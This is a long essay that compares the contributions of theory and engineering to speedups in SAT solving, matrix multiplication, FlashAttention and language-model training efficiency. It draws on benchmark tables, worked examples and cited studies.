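1. ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d
2. ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d
3. ¬a ∨ c ∨ e
4. ¬a ∨ c ∨ ¬e
5. a ∨ b

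Five variables have 32 possible settings, and each extra variable doubles the number, so 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. But formulas that come from checking chip designs or software are often much easier to solve than the worst case.

The older method, called DPLL after its four inventors, dates from the early 1960s. It guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. On the example it might go like this:

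1. Set a, b and c to true. Clause 1 now requires d to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false.
2. Set c to false instead. Clause 3 requires e to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false.
3. Go back to b, set it to false, and fail in the same two ways, because b had nothing to do with either contradiction.
4. Go back to a and set it to false. Clause 5 makes b true, and every clause holds.

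That is four failures. If the solver had guessed 20 unrelated variables between a and c, it could have failed about 2 million times.

Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, avoids this repetition. After the first failure, the solver combines clauses 1 and 2, which shows that a and c cannot both be true whatever d is, and adds the clause ¬a ∨ ¬c. It then jumps back past b, which doesn't appear in the new clause, and sets c to false because a is still true. Clauses 3 and 4 now contradict each other, and combining them with the new clause shows that a must be false. This takes two failures, no matter how many unrelated variables the solver sets between a and c. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced the method in their solver Grasp in 1996.

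### The other components

Fichte and colleagues attribute the big improvement in solver speed around 2000 to clause learning combined with jumping back over irrelevant guesses, better data structures and better branching rules.

Watched literals are one of those data structures. A solver constantly has to find clauses with only one condition left that can still hold. Chaff, a solver from 2001, watches two conditions that can still hold in each clause and doesn't check the clause again until one of them fails. It reaches the same deductions with far fewer memory accesses, so watched literals count as implementation.

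Branching rules are heuristics for choosing which variable to guess next. Grasp looked for the guess that would satisfy the most clauses, which took a lot of computing at every step. Chaff instead kept a score for each variable, raised it when the variable appeared in a newly learned clause, and gradually lowered old scores. Restarting is also a heuristic, in which the solver drops all its current guesses and starts again with the learned clauses. The solver Rsat won the 2007 SAT competition by restarting often and giving each variable the value it had last time.

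Preprocessing simplifies the formula before the search. In the example, d appears only in clauses 1 and 2, so a preprocessor can replace both with ¬a ∨ ¬c. Removing e in the same way gives ¬a ∨ c, and removing c then gives ¬a, which solves the formula without guessing. Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam used this elimination rule in 1960. It counts as theory under the broad definition, because a proof guarantees that it never changes the answer. But eliminating every variable can make a formula grow very large, so SatElite, the preprocessor used by the winning solver of 2005, applies a heuristic limit and eliminates a variable only when the formula stays small.

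None of these components counts as theory under the narrow definition, since the worst case is still exponential with all of them in place.

### The Time Leap Challenge

Fichte and colleagues compared three old solvers on a new machine with three new solvers on an old machine. The old machine was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a Xeon from 2019 that ran at 3 GHz. They used 200 formulas, mostly from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and limited each run to 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory. The table shows how many formulas each solver solved.

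| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved 77 to 106 formulas each, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 71 to 93. Counting every formula that at least one solver in a group solved, both groups reached 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

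In the table's other two combinations, the average old solver solved 53 formulas on the old machine, and the average new solver solved 191 on the new one. Software's share of this increase depends on which upgrade comes first. Upgrading the machine first adds 27 formulas and upgrading the solver then adds 111, so software accounts for 80% of the increase. In the opposite order, the solver adds 41 and the machine adds 97, so software accounts for 30%. The shares differ because each upgrade adds more formulas when the other has already been made.

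Some of that is probably due to how well each solver suits the hardware. MapleSAT won the 2019 competition and was the best solver on the new machine, but the worst of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning towards modern hardware.

In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) called the experiment "bogus" because nobody had checked whether the solvers' answers were right. zChaff took less than 0.1 seconds, without making a guess, to report that one unsatisfiable formula was satisfiable, and Grasp got the same formula wrong. Biere and colleagues found nine more conflicting answers for the old solvers on the new machine, and said correcting the errors would make the new software look much better.

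Grasp's scores in particular look doubtful. Twenty years of hardware improvements let it solve only three more formulas, yet it slightly outperformed zChaff on the new machine. When Biere and colleagues repaired the old solvers and ran them on 300 problems from the 2011 competition, Grasp solved 35 and zChaff 108. Quick wrong answers could explain both Grasp's small gain and its earlier lead over zChaff, so the tie at 124 probably overstates the old solvers' performance.

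### Knuth's solvers

Knuth's programs were run on the same test. He wrote them all in the same way, so the differences in their results should mostly reflect the methods.

| Knuth's solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 6 | 4 |
| Backtracking with preprocessing | 4 | 45 |
| Backtracking with look-ahead | 15 | 20 |
| Clause learning | 31 | 98 |
| Clause learning with preprocessing | 31 | 104 |

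On the 2019 machine, switching from plain backtracking to clause learning raised the number of solved formulas from 4 to 98. The tuned modern solvers solved 188 to 195. The change of method accounts for about half the increase, and everything developers have added since accounts for the rest. The method also mattered more than the hardware, since clause learning on the 1999 machine solved 31 formulas, compared with 4 for plain backtracking on the 2019 machine.

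On the new machine, preprocessing lets backtracking solve 41 more formulas but clause learning only 6 more, presumably because preprocessing and clause learning save much of the same work. In the five-clause example, both derive ¬a ∨ ¬c. If preprocessing had come first, clause learning would get credit for 59 formulas instead of 94.

The comparison has other confounds. Knuth's clause-learning solver also uses a different branching rule from his backtracking solver, so the 94 formulas can't be credited to clause learning alone. The step from 98 to 195 combines newer heuristics, simplification during the search, data structures and tuning, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Developers had often tuned their solvers on this same set of formulas. Fichte and colleagues also chose the set partly because Glucose could solve most of it, which limits how far modern solvers can pull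 ahead.

The number of formulas solved also doesn't measure speed directly. The formulas only modern solvers can handle are the hard ones, so the second half of the increase may have needed a much larger speedup than the first.

### Did theory produce clause learning?

Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, explains why clause learning is so much better than backtracking. When either method finds that no setting works, its steps amount to a proof by resolution, the rule that combined clauses 1 and 2 above. Clause learning keeps each clause it derives, while backtracking can use a derived clause only once and has to derive it again wherever it comes up, as with the repeated failures under b. In 2003 Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal proved that keeping clauses can make proofs exponentially shorter. In 2009 Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche proved that clause learning with restarts can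 match any resolution proof to within a polynomial factor if the solver makes ideal guesses.

The 2003 theorem came seven years after Grasp and two years after Chaff, so neither result could have caused the speedup. As with smoothed analysis and simplex, theorists explained a success that programmers had already achieved. The assumption of ideal guesses also leaves out the work of finding good ones, which takes up much of solver developers' time.

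Theorists did know the limits of the method in advance. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Beame and Sun point out in a paper in Ignatiev and Szeider (2026), *29th International Conference on Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing (SAT 2026)*, that any formula that is hard for resolution is also hard for clause learning. Changing the branching rule or speeding up the code therefore cannot remove the exponential growth.

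Clause learning is a borderline case of theory under the broad definition. The case for counting it rests on resolution, which is older than Grasp, but an engineer who had never heard of resolution could probably still have traced a contradiction back to the guesses that caused it and recorded the combination to avoid. If clause learning counts, theory may deserve credit for about half of the increase in Knuth's comparison. Otherwise it deserves very little.

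### The SAT Museum

Biere and colleagues built the SAT Museum to counter the argument, made by both Marques-Silva and Sakallah, the inventors of Grasp, that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" in close to two decades. They collected competition winners from 1992 to 2022 along with other historic solvers, and wrote nearly 10,000 lines of patches so that the old code would compile and run correctly. They then tested all the solvers on identical machines from 2016, using six sets of competition problems and a time limit of 5,000 seconds.

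| Solver | Solved of 300 (2011 problems) | Solved of 400 (2022 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992, backtracking) | 19 | 14 |
| Grasp (1997) | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 |
| MiniSat (2005) | 153 | 135 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2016) | 217 | 237 |
| MapleSAT (2018) | 231 | 237 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 235 | 245 |
| Kissat (2020) | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat (2021) | 245 | 284 |

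Progress was mostly slow from year to year, with a jump every three to five years. The winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 of the 2022 problems. The 2020 version of Kissat solved 31 more than the 2019 winner.

These counts show that progress continued but slowed. On the 2022 problems, the number solved rose by 88 between Chaff and the 2005 version of MiniSat, or 22 a year, and by 149 over the next 16 years, or about 9 a year. No technique introduced after 2005 looks as important as clause learning. Gains in the competition also may not carry over to other uses. Biere and colleagues cite a study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva in which the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better than MiniSat on most families of a related optimization problem, which requires solving a series of similar logic problems. In a later test of that kind, however, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat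 by a wide margin.

Biere and his three co-authors all enter the competition or help run it, so they have a stake in showing that new winners are better, as their paper acknowledges after a reviewer raised the point. Armin Biere's stake is especially large because he led the development of Kissat, and in 2024 even the runners-up descended from its earlier versions, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*. Developers also train their solvers on past competition problems, which favours newer solvers. But the same trend appears on the problems of 2002, which modern developers are unlikely to have tuned for. Biere and colleagues also published their code and data.

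They left the causes of the jumps for later work, though they link one jump to the arrival of preprocessing around 2006. Their counts make that doubtful. The 2005 winner ran SatElite's preprocessor before MiniSat, and MiniSat also ran alone that year. The combination solved 13 more of the 2022 problems than MiniSat alone, but 23 fewer of the 2021 problems, and on the other four sets the two were within 5 of each other. The versions of MiniSat may have differed, but the result agrees with Knuth's solvers, where preprocessing added little to clause learning. The MiniSat of 2008, which had preprocessing built in, did much better, but its developers had also changed other things.

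In the 2021 AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of AI, Lars Kotthoff tried to divide the credit for more recent progress. He ran 15 solvers from 2016 to 2020 on the same 400 problems and the same hardware, then measured each solver's contribution with a version of the Shapley value that accounts for when it appeared. Kissat contributed more than any other solver after the first year, and Kotthoff wrote that its changes were almost exclusively more efficient data structures and algorithms. He judged new techniques and better implementation equally important overall. His examples of new techniques are better heuristics, so his estimate doesn't mean that theory accounted for half of the progress.

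Even Kissat's gain may owe less to engineering than Kotthoff thought. People usually credit it to local search, which improves a complete setting of the variables by small changes, and to a related rule for choosing values. CaDiCaL had both first. Its 2019 version solved 266 of the problems from 2022, two-thirds of the way from the 2019 winner's total to Kissat's.

### Symmetry breaking and solvers written by AI

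The 2026 competition brought a gain with a clearer link to mathematics. Kissat combined with Satsuma, a preprocessor that breaks symmetries, won the main track and solved 276 problems, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) by SAtRes, a research group that also competed. In the pigeon problem all the holes are alike, so if putting the first pigeon in hole 1 fails, putting it in hole 2 will fail too. Symmetry breaking adds clauses that exclude such repeats. Those clauses don't follow from the formula by resolution, so Haken's limit doesn't apply to proofs that use them.

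Anders, Codel and Heule report in Ignatiev and Szeider's proceedings that adding Satsuma to CaDiCaL improved its score on the 2025 competition problems by 22%. The score is the average running time, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. The solver was otherwise the same, so the result isolates Satsuma's effect unusually well. Satsuma's symmetry breaking counts under the broad definition because it is proven safe, although Satsuma also needs heuristics to decide which symmetries to break first.

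Beame and Sun relied even more on theory in their design. They extended clause learning to a stronger proof system for reasoning about whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. Their prototype beat Kissat on selected problems of that kind, but it is not a better general solver.

AI systems have so far improved solvers mainly by changing their heuristics and code. In AutoSAT, by Sun and other researchers, a language model rewrites a solver's heuristics. The rewritten solver beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems, even when MiniSat's parameters had been tuned automatically, and beat the much stronger Kissat on 4. *SolSearch* (2025) reports that Z3, a solver widely used by software engineers, scored 11% better after a language model had repeatedly modified parts of its code.

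Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, built a more ambitious system in which agents based on Anthropic's Claude edited entire solvers, starting with five from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, the agents planned and wrote changes, a checker verified the new solver's answers and proofs, and a cluster of 800 machines timed it on the 400 problems of 2024. The best resulting solver solved 347 of the 2025 problems, which the agents had not seen, while the official 2025 winner solved 334 on the same hardware. Yu and colleagues call that winner human-designed but elsewhere describe it as "evolved", so this may not be a comparison between AI and human work.

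Thirteen extra problems may represent a larger speedup than they seem to. In 2026 a parallel solver solved 301 problems with 800 cores and 200 seconds per problem, while the single-core winner solved 276 with 5,000 seconds per problem. If the two tracks used the same problems, 32 times as much processor time led to only 25 more solutions, though parallel search wastes some of that time.

The agents' changes included learned rules for switching between heuristics, a new way to reward variables in the branching score, and compressed lists of watched literals. The agents also used symmetry breaking, which one of the five original solvers already had. Yu and colleagues describe no new theorem among the changes. They didn't run an ablation, because the agents had added more than 10,000 lines of code and the changes were too entangled to separate.

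Yu and colleagues still wrote the initial rules about correctness and solver design themselves. In an early trial without those rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 produced much slower solvers. For 2026, the SAT Competition put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate categories and made them ineligible for the regular prizes, according to its *Competition Tracks*. Satsuma and Kissat's win in the main track therefore doesn't show whether people still write the best solvers.

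## Speeding up a fixed algorithm by implementation

In logic and optimization solvers, methods, heuristics and code mostly changed together. The effect of implementation is easier to isolate in matrix multiplication, because a programmer can change the program and keep the algorithm. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, as part of their argument that software, algorithms and chip architecture can keep making computers faster once transistors stop shrinking. According to Mytton, in *Paper notes*, translating their four-line Python calculation into C made it 47 times faster, and the fully tuned program was 62,806 times faster than the Python version.

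### From Python to vector instructions

An MIT course on performance engineering repeats the experiment and gets slightly different results. Schardl (2023), who also worked on the original paper, gives the course's running time for each version.

| Version | Running time | Gain over previous version | Gain over Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 s | – | 1× |
| Java | 2,387 s | 8.8× | 9× |
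| C | 1,156 s | 2.1× | 18× |
| Loops reordered | 178 s | 6.5× | 118× |
| Compiler optimization switched on | 54.6 s | 3.3× | 385× |
| Loops run in parallel | 3.04 s | 18× | 6,921× |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.30 s | 2.3× | 16,197× |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 s | 1.9× | 30,272× |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 s | 1.8× | 53,292× |

(The course's table prints 1.4 for the step to blocks, but its running times give 2.3.)

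Every version does the same roughly 137 billion additions and multiplications. The Python version takes almost six hours because the interpreter has to work out at each step what kind of data it is handling. A C program is compiled into machine instructions before it runs.

Reordering the loops helps because memory holds each matrix row by row, and the processor typically fetches 64 bytes at a time, enough for eight numbers. In the original order, the innermost loop runs down a column of the second matrix, so it uses one number from each fetch and wastes the other seven. Swapping the two inner loops makes the program run along rows and use all eight.

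Splitting the matrices into blocks saves memory traffic too, and vector instructions do the same operation on several numbers at once.

Theory contributed none of the 53,292-fold gain under either the narrow or the broad definition. On a log scale, changing the programming language accounts for about 27% of the gain, running the loops in parallel for another 27%, and reordering them for 17%.

Starting from Python inflates the total. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) warns that Python is so unsuited to this task that such comparisons give "very exaggerated results". Starting from C with compiler optimization on, the gain is 140-fold, including a factor of 18 from parallel loops.

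The experiment measures the gap between careless and careful programming, not progress over time. That gap could be large even in a field that has made no progress for years. FastCode's *mxm demo* (2024) lists Intel's ready-made mathematics library at 0.41 seconds on the same task, so the tuning produced a program about as fast as one that people could already call from their own code.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

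Strassen's method changes the mathematics. Split the first matrix into quarters a and b on top and c and d below, and the second into e and f on top and g and h below. The school method finds the four quarters of the product with eight block multiplications:

ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg, cf + dh

Strassen found that seven are enough:

- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
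- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top right quarter is p₃ + p₅, because af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh. The top left is p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, the bottom left is p₂ + p₄, and the bottom right is p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆.

Each of the seven products is itself a matrix multiplication, so a program can apply the trick again. A matrix with 4,096 rows can be halved twelve times, down to single numbers. Multiplying two such matrices this way takes 7¹² (13.8 billion) multiplications instead of 8¹² (68.7 billion), a reduction by a factor of just under 5.

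The saving in total arithmetic is much smaller, because each level needs 18 block additions instead of 4. Full recursion takes 7n^2.81 − 6n², or 97 billion, operations, which improves on the school method by a factor of only 1.4. Switching to the school method once the blocks are down to 8 by 8 works best, taking 54 billion operations and raising the factor to 2.5.

Real programs save even less. *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with BLIS* (2016) explains that practical versions use only a few levels of recursion, and that on current machines the extra data movement takes more time than the extra additions. Three levels can make multiplication at most 1.5 times as fast. The method also loses a little numerical accuracy.

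Strassen's method can also be harder to run in parallel. *Acceleration of multiple precision matrix multiplication based on multi-component floating-point arithmetic* (2021) tested it against ordinary block multiplication on numbers with more digits than processors normally handle. Strassen's parallel speedup stopped at about 6-fold, even with more than eight threads. It was still the fastest method on a desktop chip with 10 threads, but block multiplication was more often the fastest on a server chip with 24.

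If a programmer could get the full 2.5-fold saving on top of all the tuning, theory's log share would be 8% measured from the Python program and 16% measured from optimized C. Both figures are probably too high for this size, because the saving is smaller in practice.

### Lower exponents without programs

Strassen's seven products give an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81. In general, a scheme that multiplies v-by-v blocks with r products gives an exponent of log r / log v. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) traces how theorists have lowered the exponent over more than half a century. Strassen's later "laser method" lowered it to 2.479 in 1987, and Coppersmith and Winograd refined that method to reach 2.3755 in 1990. More than three decades of further work on their approach has lowered it only to 2.371177.

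At 4,096 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.3755 to 2.371177 would make multiplication less than 4% faster even if the leading constants were the same. The constants are the bigger problem. These methods combine many copies of a small identity, and the exponent gets this low only as the number of copies grows, so the blocks become enormous. If the leading constant were a million, say, a method with exponent 2.371 would beat the school method only above about 1.2 billion rows. A single matrix of that size would fill roughly 10 million one-terabyte drives.

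Sherry and Thompson found little growth in leading constants except in the Coppersmith–Winograd line of matrix multiplication algorithms, and they know of no implementation of any algorithm in that line.

In October 2026 an AI-generated proof from OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25. An algorithm with that exponent and the school method's constant would need 512 times fewer operations than the school method at 4,096 rows. But *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the proof constructs no algorithm and gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon supplied an explicit algorithm, which Pass calls "galactic". Its exponent depends on a whole number c and can be just above 2.367 when c is 10, or just above 2.261 when c is 100, but getting close to those limits takes ever larger blocks.

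### Attention with less memory traffic

Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token (a word or part of a word) to the others. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. With N tokens, these form three matrices Q, K and V, and attention computes:

S = αQKᵀ, P = softmax(S), output = PV

S holds a score for every pair of tokens, multiplied by a fixed factor α. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for a token is the weighted average of the values.

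For 32,768 tokens with 128 numbers each, Q has about 4 million entries but S has over a billion. A straightforward program writes S to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to compute P, writes P, and reads P back. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, works through S in small tiles inside the chip's fast memory and never stores all of it.

The difficulty is that softmax divides by the sum of a whole row, which the program doesn't know until it reaches the last tile. FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running sum, and rescales its earlier results when a larger score turns up. Here is an example with powers of 2 in place of the usual powers of e:

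1. One token has scores 1 and 3 in the first tile and 4 in the second, and the matching values are 10, 20 and 30. Computed all at once, the weights are 2, 8 and 16, and the weighted average is 660/26, or 25.4.
2. In the first tile the largest score is 3. Subtracting it from both scores gives weights of 1/4 and 1, a sum of 1.25 and a weighted total of 22.5.
3. The second tile raises the maximum to 4, so the program halves both running figures. It then adds a weight of 1 and a value of 30, which gives 1.625 and 41.25.
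4. Dividing 41.25 by 1.625 gives 25.4 again.

The output is the same apart from rounding, and the amount of arithmetic doesn't fall, so most of the gain comes from implementation and hardware fit. Working in tiles depends on the rescaling rule, which is a very small piece of mathematics, so a generous reading of the broad definition could give theory some credit.

The first version of FlashAttention made training GPT-2, an early language model, up to 3 times faster. The second, in 2023, was about twice as fast as the first, and the third, in 2024, was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the second on Nvidia's H100 chip. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bottleneck shifted with the H100's successor, the B200, because the new chip more than doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, to 2.25 quadrillion operations a second, but computes exponentials at the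 same rate per clock cycle as before.

Each of the B200's processing units can do 8,192 matrix operations per cycle but only 16 exponentials. In a typical tile, attention needs 512 matrix operations for every exponential, so the two now take equally long. On the H100 the exponentials took half as long as the matrix operations.

FlashAttention-4 computes 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a short polynomial on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. The polynomial's error is far smaller than the rounding error of 16-bit numbers. The program also skips rescaling unless the running maximum has risen enough to matter, and corrects for this at the end. In the forward pass, which computes the model's output, FlashAttention-4 runs 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of Nvidia's cuDNN library and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as an implementation in Triton, a higher-level GPU programming language.

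By the time the paper came out in March 2026, newer versions of cuDNN included many of the same techniques and had caught up. These gains can also be lost when the hardware changes. FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200, so engineers have to redo part of the work for each generation of chips, although AI systems now write some of these programs.

### The hardware lottery

In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the chips and software of their day, even when other ideas might have been better. She called this the hardware lottery. One of her main examples is deep neural networks. Researchers had the central ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the networks succeeded only when people ran them on GPUs, chips originally designed for video games.

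Attention and matrix multiplication both fit her argument. Before FlashAttention, researchers had proposed many approximate versions of attention that needed far fewer steps but often ran no faster, because they did nothing to reduce memory traffic. Strassen's method has a similar problem on the B200, whose matrix units multiply whole tiles by the school method, 128 rows at a time. If recursion has to stop at blocks of that size, a matrix with 4,096 rows allows only five levels, which can save at most a factor of 1.95.

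Hooker's argument is hard to test because nobody can rerun the history of computing with different chips. "Lottery" also makes the process sound more random than it is, because chip designers respond to the algorithms people use. Zadouri and colleagues note, for example, that the B300, the next chip in the series, doubles the rate of exponentials. Still, the argument is a reason not to conclude from a low theory share that the ideas were poor. Some may have lacked a suitable machine, as Gallager's error-correcting codes did for three decades.

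### Where tuning stops

Tuning can't push a program past the machine's peak speed, the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. The best program in the MIT course runs at 42% of peak, so perfect tuning could make it at most 2.4 times faster. FlashAttention-4 reaches 71%, so it could become at most 1.4 times faster. The speedup from an asymptotic improvement has no such limit, because it keeps growing with the size of the input. This is the main reason not to conclude from the 53,292-fold gain that engineering matters more than theory.

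Suppose one method takes n² steps and another takes n log₂ n, and tuning makes each step of the quadratic method S times faster than a step of the other. The two take equally long when n²/S = n log₂ n, or:

n / log₂ n = S

| Speed advantage per step of the quadratic method (S) | Input size where the two are equal |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59 |
| 100 | 996 |
| 1,000 | 13,700 |
| 53,292 | 1.07 million |

Even with the whole gain from the course, the quadratic method is slower than the n log n method above about a million items, and more than 600 times slower at a billion. In practice it would become slower at a much smaller size, because programmers can tune the n log n method as well, and only the difference in tuning counts towards S.

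The reply is much weaker when the exponents are close. Strassen's saving in multiplications grows by a factor of only 8/7 each time n doubles. To match the 140-fold gain from tuning optimized C, n would have to be about 137 billion. Quadratic growth does limit attention, however. FlashAttention still computes a score for every pair of tokens, so going from 32,000 tokens to a million takes almost 1,000 times as much work.

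John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes two speedups from his own programming in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*. As a student, he spent three days rewriting a simulation of chemical reactions in C. It became about 100 times faster, so he could run it on his laptop in an hour instead of booking a supercomputer. He also timed multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows each, which took over 130 seconds with three plain Python loops and 40 milliseconds with the NumPy library.

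His largest gains came from reducing the number of steps. One program counted how often pairs of English and French words appeared in matching sentences by checking each of 900 million word pairs against each of 100,000 sentences. He cut these 90 trillion checks to about 10 million by going through the sentences and counting only the pairs that occur in them. He also sped up a Facebook method that estimates how close two friends are, reducing it from O(n⁴) to O(n²), a 250,000-fold gain for someone with 500 friends.

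Wentworth concludes that asymptotic improvements are usually either useless or worth a factor of 1,000 or more. He draws on his most memorable cases as a programmer, which are weak evidence of how common such gains are, and Strassen's method is a counterexample because it gives a modest but useful gain on large matrices. His cases also show that an asymptotic gain doesn't require new theory. Wentworth fixed the word-counting problem by swapping the order of the loops, and he thinks the most common improvement of this type in software engineering is adding a database index, which programmers have known how to do for decades.

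## Efficiency gains in training language models

Researchers compare methods for training language models by how much computation each needs to reach the same quality. Running time is enough to compare two programs for matrix multiplication, because every correct program gives the same answer. Training a language model has no single correct result, and a new method usually changes both the amount of computation and the quality of the model.

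Loss is the usual measure of a language model's quality. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always 1 in 20, the loss is 3.0. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable.

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D tokens of training text, it is roughly 6ND, because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the program calculates how to adjust the parameters.

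A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from N and D. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind arrived at this one:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.99. Its successor Chinchilla took about the same computation to train, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, but its predicted loss is 1.94. By the same formula, a model with Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens would reach 1.99 with about a quarter of Gopher's computation. The better balance therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 4, the factor by which it reduces the computation needed for the same performance.

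### Estimates from published models

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, with later networks. They retrained most of its successors from public code and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The best network by 2019, EfficientNet, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

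The 44-fold gain depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have lowered the gain to 30. Shrinking the training steps more smoothly often raised a newer network's measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that, on a stricter measure of accuracy, the computation needed to reach 60% halved every 7.7 months, while the computation needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months.

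For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues took a statistical approach in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which N and D grow more effective each year:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)), effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The fitted values of a and b are higher when newer models have lower losses than expected from their size and data. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

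Extending this trend over ten years gives the often-quoted 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, though people usually date the gain from 2012 to 2023. Over ten years, the confidence interval runs from about 340-fold to about 100 million-fold. No direct comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. They estimate that the computation used in training grew about a million-fold over the same period, so algorithms would account for 42% of the combined gain on a log scale.

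Estimates of algorithmic progress can also be biased because developers choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the bias can go in either direction. If developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes part of the gain from the methods to the data and understates algorithmic progress. If better methods let developers use less data, the fit underestimates how useful data is and overstates progress.

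Whitfill's evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimate the rate of progress. In experiments with a fixed method, the exponent on data is about 0.37, but their fit gives only about 0.04. They divide by this exponent to get the yearly rate, so a rough correction would make the rate about nine times smaller. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The correction is probably too large, because it would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about 3-fold, which is less than controlled experiments have found even with tiny models. The objection still applies to nearly every estimate based on published models, including the one behind the "2–6x per year" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

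### Testing one change at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, avoided this problem by training their own models. They began with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They then replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200.

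| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's main computation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

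Normalization rescales the numbers that pass through the network. The optimizer determines how each parameter changes after an error. Position encoding marks the order of the tokens. An activation function is a simple curve that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. If the separate gains multiplied, the Transformer would be 21.7 times more efficient, but the measured difference was 7.9-fold. Undoing four of the later changes together reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate effects predicts 3.55. Both measured figures are uncertain, since individual training curves give 5.9 instead of 7.9 and 2.7 instead of 1.33.

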